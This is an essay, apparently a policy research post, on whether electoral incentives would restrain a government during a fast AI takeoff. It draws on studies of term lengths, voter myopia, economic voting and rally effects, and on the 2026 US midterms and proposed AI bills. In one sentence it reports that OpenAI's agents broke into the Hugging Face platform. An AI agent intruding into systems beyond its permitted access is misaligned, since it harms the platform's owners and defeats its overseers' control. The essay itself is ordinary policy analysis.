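Argentina has twice assigned term lengths to national legislators by lottery. In 1984, half of the 254 members of the lower house drew two-year terms and the other half drew four-year terms. In 2001, senators drew terms of two, four or six years. Because the assignment was random, Dal Bó and Rossi could compare otherwise similar legislators with different term lengths in *Term Length and Political Performance*.

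Argentine legislators with longer terms worked harder during their first two years than those with shorter terms. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the research, puts the difference at 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate, on indices that include attendance and bills. Lower-house members with four-year terms attended 12% more committee meetings and got nearly twice as many of their own bills approved.

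Campaigning doesn't seem to explain the result, because senators with six-year terms did more than those with four-year terms even in the first two years, when neither group was campaigning. The researchers concluded that people put more work into long projects if they expect to be around for the results. Legislators in competitive seats responded most to longer terms, which supports this explanation, because those in safe seats expected to stay anyway.

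*Fiscal Policy and Politicians’ Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) provides similar evidence for executives from 21 US states that lengthened governors' terms from two years to four between 1937 and 2008. State spending and revenue each fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, and most of the spending cuts were to current spending rather than investment. The effect was concentrated where governors expected a close race, so longer terms don't seem to have worked by freeing governors from electoral pressure. Longer terms also attracted candidates with more education and political experience.

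These studies measure effort and budgets, not a leader's willingness to give up power. A longer term could encourage a president to invest in safety research, but it could also give them more time to misuse AI before facing voters. Still, the studies give some reason to doubt that annual elections would lead to more careful decisions. A government that faced voters next month might prefer an impressive product launch to a safety test whose benefits would come after the election.

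### What voters notice and remember

Voters sometimes punish bad conduct when they learn about it. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, an earlier study of the Brazilian audits, Ferraz and Finan (2006) compared municipalities that the government audited before an election with those it audited afterwards. Releasing the results beforehand reduced mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there were local radio stations.

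About 40% of Brazilian mayors won re-election in this period, so a 20% reduction would be roughly eight percentage points. Using 0.08 for Δp in the worked example gives a penalty of about 0.7, too little to outweigh a gain of 1 even if the election is certain to count. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers all audited mayors, including those whose audits found little. Still, it suggests a Δp of 0.3 may be too high.

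Voters find it harder to reward precautions than to punish corruption, because they can't see the damage that precautions prevent. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

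The same problem would affect precautions during a takeoff. Suppose the government could delay a new AI system by three months to test it, and skipping the test would create a 10% chance of a disaster before the election. If a disaster would cut the leader's chance of re-election by 50 percentage points, skipping the test lowers that chance by only five points on average. In the worked example, that is a penalty of about 0.4, so the leader would skip the test for a gain of 1, even though voters would punish a disaster severely.

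If the disaster would come only after the election, the government would lose no votes in that election by skipping the test, but it could lose votes by running the test and delaying products that people want. The vice president in AI 2027's slower ending has the same difficulty winning votes for an averted disaster.

Voters also give too much weight to recent events. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, investigated why US presidential elections depend much more on the economy in the election year than on growth over the whole term. In their surveys and experiments, people said they wanted to judge the whole term but judged the most recent year instead because it was easier to assess. Giving people clear figures for the whole term largely corrected the mistake.

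A government that took a serious risk in early 2027 might therefore have little to fear if 2028 went well. Clear information could help, as it did in the experiments, but no simple figure, and certainly not the economic growth rate, measures how carefully a government handled AI over four years.

Some political scientists doubt that voters can hold governments to account at all. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* quotes Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who call election outcomes "essentially random choices among the available parties". If this were literally true, Δp would be zero and leaders would have no electoral reason to behave well. The Brazilian results are evidence against such a strong claim, since mayors who could run again stole less and voters punished those whom the audits exposed.

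### Can voters do well with little information?

Voters may not need to know much to restrain a government. In Ferejohn's model, voters judge only results and ignore campaign promises, yet they still give the officeholder a reason to make an effort. Alt and colleagues use a model that requires even less of voters, who care only about the next period and see only whether the result was good or bad. Competent politicians who can run again still make an effort in this model if doing so isn't too burdensome.

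List and Sturm (2006) point out that voters may also sensibly stay uninformed about issues that have little effect on them, because learning about everything would take too much time. Yet their study found that term limits affect even environmental policy, which suggests that governors still expect some voters to pay attention to it. Before a takeoff, a small number of well-informed voters could similarly make politicians more careful about AI policy.

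*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth and colleagues, 2018) makes the related argument that it can be rational for voters to punish a government after a natural disaster, although this is often treated as irrational because no government causes hurricanes. A hurricane can reveal that a government neglected its flood defences, whose condition voters could not easily judge beforehand. The possibility of being exposed this way gives governments a reason to prepare.

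This is a good reply to the charge that voters are foolish, but it doesn't much increase the electoral reward for precautions voters can't see. Even rational voters may give no credit for preparation if they can't tell useful spending from waste, and they need an event before the election that reveals the difference. During a takeoff, a serious but limited AI accident could do this by showing whether the government had insisted on proper testing. If no accident happened before the vote, voters couldn't tell whether the government had been careful or lucky.

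## What did the 2026 US midterm elections do to AI policy?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are the best test so far of whether voters can influence AI policy while AI is advancing quickly. They gave control of Congress to the Democrats, who want stricter AI rules. But few voters based their choice on AI, and the new Congress can't enact those rules without the president's signature or many Republican votes.

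The midterms were a very limited test of whether elections can constrain a government during a fast AI takeoff. The presidency wasn't on the ballot, so voters could punish Donald Trump only by voting against his party. And although AI research had sped up, no fast takeoff had finished, so voters weren't judging how the government had handled one.

By 5 December, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173, with two Louisiana seats awaiting runoffs. This was the largest House majority for either party since 1990. In the Senate, Democrats gained nine seats and will hold 56 of the 100, counting two independents who caucus with them. Republicans had controlled both chambers before the vote.

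### How much did AI affect the vote?

Few voters named AI as their main concern. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country, against 29% for the cost of living and 14% for political corruption. The figures were still low in October. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue. Less than 0.5% said AI or data centres would matter most to their vote, while 22% said the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

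*Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026) reports that voters were angry about high prices and the Iran war and worried about corruption. NBC's exit polls found that economic issues concerned voters most and that voters heavily preferred Democrats on them (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Voters had these economic concerns even though the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, by the government's estimate.

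AI still played some part, mainly through the data centres that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. This is compatible with the other polls, because voters can have major concerns besides their main one.

Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their community, but these Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Candidates who supported data centres lost almost no votes among them. Voters in a congressional election have to choose between whole parties, so a politician can take an unpopular position on AI and keep the votes of people who disagree with it.

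Opposition to data centres grew quickly before the election, from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for wider debates, including those about inequality and the political influence of technology billionaires. If so, polls that ask people to name one issue understate AI's influence, because some of the anger about prices and corruption was partly about AI companies. It would also make a vote against data centres weak evidence of what the voter wants done about superhuman AI.

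Candidates evidently thought the subject would win votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that technology and AI ranked sixth among Democrats' advertising topics by spending. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI could cause human extinction.

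In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. That could be true of close contests, where a small group of voters with strong feelings can change the result. But Democrats won the national House vote by more than 14 percentage points, so AI isn't needed to explain most of their gains.

### What happened when voters could decide directly?

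Voters in some places could vote on data centres separately from the parties. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local ballot measures, and voters went against data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while four, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Illinois had seven measures, some only advisory, and voters opposed development in all of them.

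These results are much clearer evidence of what voters want than the congressional results. They also show how quickly a direct vote can produce a rule, since the rule doesn't need approval from Congress or the president. But the places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, and the usual complaints were local ones about water, electricity, noise and land.

State governments could extend the effect. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the incoming Democratic governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wants to end a tax exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned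 US data centre capacity.

Restrictions on this scale would slow a takeoff that lasted several years, particularly if AI needed ever more chips to keep up the pace, as in the AI Futures Project's median case. They would slow a takeoff in 2027 much less, because a ban on new data centres leaves the chips in existing ones running, and a data centre that a town blocked in November 2026 would probably not have opened in time to contribute much.

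### Did the AI companies' money work?

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic did not allow its donations to be spent on elections. Anthropic's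 chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In the June Democratic primary for a House seat, the industry's network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

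After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on one competitive race, backing Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

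Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan also reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Wins in safe seats don't show that a candidate's position on AI mattered either, because those candidates would have won anyway.

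The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, so a voter who responded to one may not have known it had anything to do with AI policy.

The spending could still affect policy by making politicians afraid of being targeted. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, which gave legislators who expected that money to be spent against them a reason to oppose regulation. The threat looks weaker after South Carolina. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

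### What could the new Congress do?

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the election will decide what happens to AI, even though AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also separates AI's role in the election from the election's effect on AI policy. Before the vote, industry-backed groups argued that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes and that safety groups would take credit for victories they hadn't caused. The polls largely support the first claim, but neither claim implies that policy will stay the same, because a party that wins because of grocery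 prices can still regulate AI.

Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted the returns on AI spending, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Analysts cited in Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) still expected strong capital spending on AI in 2027.

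Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in the version revised by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
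- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with a fast takeoff. Requiring approval before release might not stop one, because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could slow the feedback loop.

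Democrats may not spend their first months on a law like this. Their 100-day agenda concentrates on the cost of living, including votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance subsidies. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, said his priorities would include protecting consumers from data centres' effect on energy costs. That is the part of AI policy closest to what angered voters. Controlling the speed of AI research has much less to do with that anger, so a politician who dropped the issue might lose few votes.

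Some of the new members of Congress care about AI policy. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, said before the election that AI was the most important issue, and that he supports a ban on superintelligence. He can't pass a ban alone, but he can press for hearings and amendments.

### How long would a new law take?

The new Congress cannot act until it meets on 3 January 2027, 61 days after the vote. By 5 December, with four weeks of that gap left, new frontier models had already come out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six days after the election, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol later that month or shortly before.

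Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would then have to persuade four Republicans to join them. Hashim thinks this will be easier than before because the defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump.

The president can then veto the bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 House Republicans, depending on the Louisiana runoffs. That would be a major revolt against a president of their own party. AsiaOne therefore considers any AI legislation unlikely to pass while Trump is in office.

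AI rules could still become law despite Trump's veto power. Democrats could attach them to a bill that has to pass every year, so that Trump would have to reject the whole bill to block them. A serious AI accident could also persuade enough Republicans to override a veto. Or Trump might sign a bill willingly. Hashim argues that Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat. He also argues that AI companies may soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2029.

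Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take up to 18 months to start after the bill was signed. The table uses the full 18 months and, for the quick route, an assumed signing date at the end of March 2027.

| Step | Date | Months after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections | 3 November 2026 | 0 |
| New Congress meets | 3 January 2027 | 2 |
| President signs the bill, on roughly Hashim's timetable | End of March 2027 | 5 |
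| Most measures have started | End of September 2028 | 23 |
| Next regular federal election | 7 November 2028 | 24 |
| If Trump blocks the bill, a new president can sign one | 20 January 2029 | 27 |
| Most measures have started under the new president | July 2030 | 45 |

On the quick route, most of the law would take effect about five weeks before the next election. A nine-month takeoff that began on the day of the midterms would end in early August 2027, almost 14 months before most of the law took effect. Congress could avoid this delay by writing a law whose main powers began on the day the president signed it. But a new regulator would still need to hire people who understood the most advanced systems, while AI companies competed for the same people.

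Congressional investigations could start much sooner because they don't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democrats on House committees asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers hadn't intended. The Democrats couldn't compel answers while in the minority, but a committee majority can issue a subpoena, which a company might fight in court.

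Voters and other members of Congress could learn from hearings that a takeoff was under way. That might be the fastest useful effect of the midterms, although hearings couldn't stop a takeoff by themselves.

### Did the approaching vote change behaviour?

If elections restrain governments in advance, some of the midterms' effect should have appeared before 3 November. Trump's statements offer some evidence of this. By late August, opposition to data centres had led him to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

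Trump's tone then softened. The White House accord on AI safety followed in late September and the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. By 19 November, after the election, he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

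A president who feared the voters might behave this way, making concessions as the election approached and becoming less accommodating afterwards. But he gave up little by making them, since neither the accord nor the task force had created any enforceable rules. If the election influenced him, it affected what he said more than what companies had to do.

The timing also fits other explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which made the risks harder to dismiss. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, so Trump may have been following the industry rather than the voters. His November remark was also addressed to foreign governments, and he may have been objecting to international rules.

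The "hoax" remark is also some evidence against the electoral explanation. Trump made it only 50 days before the vote, when most voters already opposed data centres. A president who was watching public opinion closely would have had good reason to change his tone earlier.

Congress provides a better test than Trump because its members could lose their own seats. The Republican majority mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions, even though every House seat was on the ballot and most voters in an October Reuters poll wanted new regulations. Republicans may have opposed restrictions on principle or followed the president. They may also have judged, mostly correctly, that voters would base their votes on prices and the war instead.

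## Would economic growth or a security crisis help the government win?

Either could help if the timing were right. An AI boom would win votes mainly if ordinary households gained from it before the election, and most crises would help only if they came late in the term. Growth alone isn't enough, since the president's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026 while the economy was growing quickly.

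A president who expects an economic boom to win the next election for their party has less to fear from voters, and so less reason to be careful during a takeoff.

### How much does growth help?

Economic voting is a form of retrospective voting in which people support the incumbent when the economy has done well and oppose the incumbent when it has done badly. This makes sense if a strong economy is a sign of a competent government.

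In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, Brender and Drazen (2006) tested whether economic growth helped leaders win re-election, using 347 election campaigns in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003. In poorer countries and new democracies, each extra percentage point of average annual growth per person over a leader's term raised the chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points. In developed countries, growth made no significant difference. The published version (Brender and Drazen, 2008) reached the same conclusion.

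Voters in developed countries punished inflation and deficits instead. Improving the budget balance by 1% of GDP in the election year raised a leader's chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points. A government that borrowed heavily to pay for a boom before the vote would therefore probably lose support, but one with a large income from AI could spend more without borrowing.

The United States seems to be an exception. Brender and Drazen cite earlier research, starting with Ray Fair's in 1978, that found a significant effect of growth on presidential elections. They suggest this may be partly because the US economy is large and relatively closed, which gives Americans more reason to hold their own government responsible for it.

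In later versions of Fair's equation, the president's party gains roughly two-thirds of a percentage point of the two-party vote for each extra point of growth in the election year. If an AI boom added six points to growth, the party would gain about four points of the vote, which would shift the margin by about eight. No presidential candidate has won the popular vote by that much since 1996. But Fair estimated the equation from ordinary booms and recessions, so it may not hold for growth far outside that range.

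The boom might also help the party's next candidate less than it would help the sitting president. Brender and Drazen extended their sample to campaigns in which a leader had died or reached a term limit and the party ran someone else. These replacements won less often. Trump can't run in 2028, so the Republican candidate would have to claim credit for another person's record.

### Do voters reward governments for luck?

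Much of an AI boom might happen no matter who was in office. *Are Voters Rational?* (Wolfers 2002) tested whether voters reward luck by looking at how changes in the world price of oil, which US state governors don't control, affected governors' re-election. Voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the price rose and remove them when it fell.

Voters made some allowance for circumstances when judging governors. In *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, an article for general readers, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) describe the results from every governor's race since the Second World War. Voters compared their state's economy with the national one, and the study found no general tendency to punish governors for a national downturn. But voters missed less obvious causes, such as the effect of oil prices on their own state.

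Voters could fairly easily discount an AI boom in the same way if it raised incomes all over the world. But if the gains were concentrated in the country with the leading AI project, that country would do better than its neighbours, as it would under a good government. Voters could then credit the president for growth that came from having the best AI companies in the country.

Other researchers have a higher opinion of voters. Ebeid and Rodden, in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, assume voters understand how little they can learn about a governor from growth driven by weather, commodity prices or federal policy. Brender and Drazen found some evidence that voters in poorer countries rewarded governments for the part of growth that came from domestic causes, but not for the part that came from the world economy.

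*Learning about voter rationality* argues that voters can learn about a government from a hurricane. The same could be true of a sudden windfall from AI, because voters would see whether the government spent the money well. They would then have good reason to respond to how it used the money, but not to re-elect it simply because the money arrived.

### What if the windfall goes to the government?

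If the government owned the leading AI project or taxed it heavily, part of the gains would go into the public budget. Researchers can study how extra public money affects elections in Brazil, where the federal government gives towns more money once their population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are similar except for the money.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) used these thresholds to estimate the effect of a 10% increase in transfers. The increase raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points and the incidence of severe corruption by 7.3 points. It also lowered the share of challengers with a degree by 2.7 points, so mayors who received more money faced weaker opponents.

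In their model, voters see the public services they get but not how much the mayor takes. The value of those services is

g = θ(τ − r)

where τ is the budget, r is what the mayor takes for personal benefit and θ is the mayor's competence. Suppose voters expect the mayor to take 10 from a budget of 100. If the mayor takes 19, services are 10% worse than expected, and voters conclude that the mayor is 10% less competent than they really are. Now suppose the budget is 1,000 and voters expect the mayor to take 100. Taking an extra 9 makes services only 1% worse, which voters would barely notice.

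The model therefore predicts that voters will punish corruption less when the budget is larger. As evidence of this, Brollo and colleagues found that mayors exposed by federal audits lost less support in towns just above the thresholds.

This is a serious problem for electoral accountability during a takeoff, because AI could greatly increase τ. In the earlier example, cutting the electoral penalty from 30 percentage points to 10 was enough to free the leader from restraint. A large windfall could have the same effect without anyone interfering with the vote.

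The effect probably depends on a country's institutions. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied offshore oil royalties that Brazilian towns received more or less at random. They found that the money helped incumbents where institutions were weak, and expected no such effect where institutions were strong, because officials there find it harder to trade public money for votes. US federal institutions are strong by this standard, but audits and court cases take time, and a government could spend a great deal of AI revenue before they finished.

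### Could payments turn AI revenue into votes?

The simplest way to use AI revenue to win support is to give it to people. Uruguay tried something similar on a small scale after a severe economic crisis. A new left-wing government took office in March 2005 and began a temporary programme for the poorest households the next month. The programme paid each household about $70 a month, more than half the average income applicants reported, and reached nearly 10% of the country's households.

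A score based on each household's circumstances decided who qualified for the transfers. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) compared households just on either side of the cutoff and found that recipients were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one. The published version (Manacorda et al., 2011) gives 11 to 13 points.

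The extra support was still there in the year after the payments stopped. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters who knew little about politics treated the money as a sign of whom the government cared about, and therefore of what it would do next. Voters may also have felt grateful. Either way, a government could make payments during a takeoff, a year before the election, and keep some of the benefit. Payments that were still arriving on election day would presumably work better, since voters might fear that the other party would stop them.

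The effect on the whole Uruguayan electorate would have been small, because a 12-point gain among 10% of households is only 1.2 points nationally. Payments to everyone could have a much larger effect, but paying $1,000 a month to each of about 130 million US households would cost nearly $1.6 trillion a year. For most of these households, the $1,000 would still be a far smaller share of income than the Uruguayan payments were.

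Government payments to voters don't guarantee re-election. In spring 2020 the US Treasury sent most adults up to $1,200 and printed Donald Trump's name on the paper cheques, but he lost the election that November. The pandemic and recession make it hard to tell how much the payments affected the vote.

From January 2027, a Republican president would also need Democratic votes in Congress for a national AI payment, and both parties would then claim the credit. The president could try to bypass Congress by pressing AI companies to give people free services or a share of their profits.

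### Why didn't growth help the Republicans in 2026?

Consumer spending and AI investment helped the economy grow at a 4.3% rate before the midterms, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Yet three-quarters of voters described the economy as either not good or poor in a poll covered by ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026).

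Prices are probably the main explanation. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, petrol cost more than $4 a gallon from March until June. Even after the price fell below $4, about a third of Americans approved of Trump's handling of the economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump low approval rating unchanged amid Iran deal*. In August, a UMass Amherst poll put his overall approval at 32%, and the pollster blamed the war, a trade dispute with Canada and the rising cost of petrol, groceries, utilities and housing. This fits Brender and Drazen's finding that voters in rich countries punish inflation but give little credit for growth.

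The type of growth may also have mattered. Building a data centre adds to national output long before it makes any household better off, and the higher electricity demand can make some households worse off. The 4.3% figure was an upward revision that the government published three weeks after the election, so it could not have influenced anyone's vote.

Missing jobs are a possible but weaker explanation. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

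Even if all 1.5 million of these people had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats, they could not have decided the result. With a turnout of about 115 million, close to that of 2018, the national margin would have moved by less than three percentage points, a small fraction of the Democrats' lead. The shortage of jobs could have influenced far more people if it worried parents and students, but that worry is hard to separate from anger about prices.

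Workers' share of national income is also shrinking. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Few voters follow this statistic, but many would notice if their pay didn't keep up with a booming economy.

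The midterms are limited evidence about a presidential election after a takeoff. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms whatever the economy is doing, and growth of 4.3% is small compared with what some people expect from superhuman AI. But the result suggests that a government can't rely on national output to win votes.

### Who would get the gains, and when?

If workers' share of income falls from s₀ to s₁ while the economy grows by a proportion g, their total pay rises only if

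(1 + g) × s₁ > s₀

Suppose the economy grew by 20% in a year, and workers' share of it started at 49.6%. Their total pay would fall if that share dropped below about 41.3%. A takeoff could cause both the growth and the drop in workers' share, because AI that does people's jobs raises output and weakens workers' bargaining position. Cheaper goods and services would make up for some of the lost pay.

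Investors would probably gain first, since share prices rise as soon as people expect higher profits. But the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares. Most voters would gain only through higher wages, lower prices or government payments.

Payments could arrive quickly. Uruguay's government started its programme about a month after taking office. Its food cards took longer, and only about 70% of recipient households had one by early 2007. New AI software could also spread within months. New medicines and cheaper housing or energy would take longer.

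In AI 2027, the takeoff ends eleven months before the next presidential election. That would be enough time to send people money but probably not enough to transform healthcare or housing. Companies could also replace many workers in that time, so the government might face voters after the disruption but before most of the benefits. If the takeoff ended two years before an election, the government would have longer to distribute the gains, which might make it harder to defeat even if it had taken reckless risks.

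### How much does a crisis help?

The rally effect is the rise in a leader's approval that often follows a war, an attack or another national crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described it in a 1970 paper about US presidents. He looked for dramatic, sharply focused international events that directly involved the country and its president. People may become more patriotic after such an event, and opposition politicians may stop criticising the government for a while, so voters hear less against it.

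*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) gives the sizes of the best-known rallies in presidential approval. Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. George H. W. Bush gained 30 points from the 1991 Gulf War, and George W. Bush gained 39 after the attacks of September 2001, reaching 90%.

These boosts faded at different speeds. The younger Bush's approval was still in the mid-60s in November 2002, 14 months after the attacks, and his party gained seats in both chambers that month. His father's approval had fallen below its pre-war level by the end of 1991. Barack Obama gained six points when US forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 and had lost them all by 30 June, according to Wikipedia's *Rally 'round the flag effect*.

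The first months of COVID-19 had a similar effect in many countries. World leaders' approval rose by an average of 14 points in the first 120 days of 2020, according to an announcement by the UNC College of Arts & Sciences (2020), although Trump's rose only modestly. His approval then fell back to its earlier level, according to Scientific American. *Corona Politics* (Herrera, Konradt and colleagues, 2020), a study of 35 countries, found that governments gained support in the first weeks but lost it later where cases kept growing.

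People may approve of a leader without voting for the leader's party, so the most useful estimate is of voting intention. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey already under way when seven Western European countries started lockdowns in March 2020 to compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. Lockdowns raised the share who intended to vote for the leader's party by 4.1 to 4.3 percentage points.

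Bol and colleagues doubt that this was purely a rally effect, because support didn't rise with the number of deaths and closing schools or workplaces had no effect on it. They think people understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them.

If that is right, a government could gain support during a takeoff by taking drastic, visible action against a danger that people already recognised, such as shutting down an AI system that had caused serious harm. It would gain much less by preventing the harm.

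### Why some crises don't help

Leaders can lose an election soon after winning a war, as Winston Churchill did in 1945. Germany surrendered in May, when more than 80% of Britons approved of him. Two months later, before that rally had time to fade, Labour defeated his Conservatives in a landslide. Many voters admired Churchill as a war leader but preferred Labour's peacetime plans for housing, jobs and healthcare. A government that brought its country safely through a takeoff could lose in the same way if voters thought its opponents would share the gains more fairly.

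George H. W. Bush ran for re-election in November 1992, 20 months after the Gulf War ended. By then there had been a recession, and he won only 37% of the vote.

The Iran war of 2026 did not raise Trump's approval. His average approval was 41% just before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and 39% when a ceasefire came on 7 April, according to Ramsay and Gallagher. It fell again from late July, after renewed strikes killed several Americans. *Trump's approval holds at record low* (Lange, 2026) reported on 24 August that support for the war was at its lowest since the conflict's early days.

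One reason is that most voters saw no emergency. The Washington Times (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of voters said Iran had posed no imminent threat, and 62% said Trump hadn't clearly explained why he attacked. In the war's second week, 71% expected it to last months or longer. The government had also done nothing to prepare the public for the attack. Rising petrol prices made the war less popular, but Ramsay and Gallagher argue that people's objections went well beyond the cost of fuel.

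Iran is less unusual than the famous rallies suggest. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris found that only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War had clearly raised a president's approval. People remember the 2001 rally because it was so large.

A president who tried to rally the country against a foreign AI project would face the same difficulty Trump had with Iran. The evidence might be secret, and a rival's training run is much harder to picture than an attack on New York. An AI-enabled attack on the power grid would be more likely to rally the country. But if the country's own leading AI project had caused the damage, voters might blame the government, especially if it owned or directed the project.

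### How late would a crisis have to come?

If a rally starts at B points of approval and loses half its remaining size every h months, then after t months there are

B × 2^(−t/h)

points left. In 2020, an average rise of 14 points in approval went with a rise of about 4 points in intended votes, though these figures come from different groups of countries. On that rough basis, a government would need about 10 points of approval left on election day to gain 3 points of the vote, enough to decide a fairly close election.

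The table shows how late a crisis would have to come to leave that much. The half-lives for 2001 and 1991 roughly match how quickly the two Bushes' approval fell in the months after each crisis, but the other two are guesses.

| Rally | Assumed half-life | Latest useful gap before the vote | Earliest useful date for the 2028 election | Share of a four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 points, as in September 2001 | 9 months | 18 months | May 2027 | 37% |
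| 30 points, as in the Gulf War | 5 months | 8 months | March 2028 | 17% |
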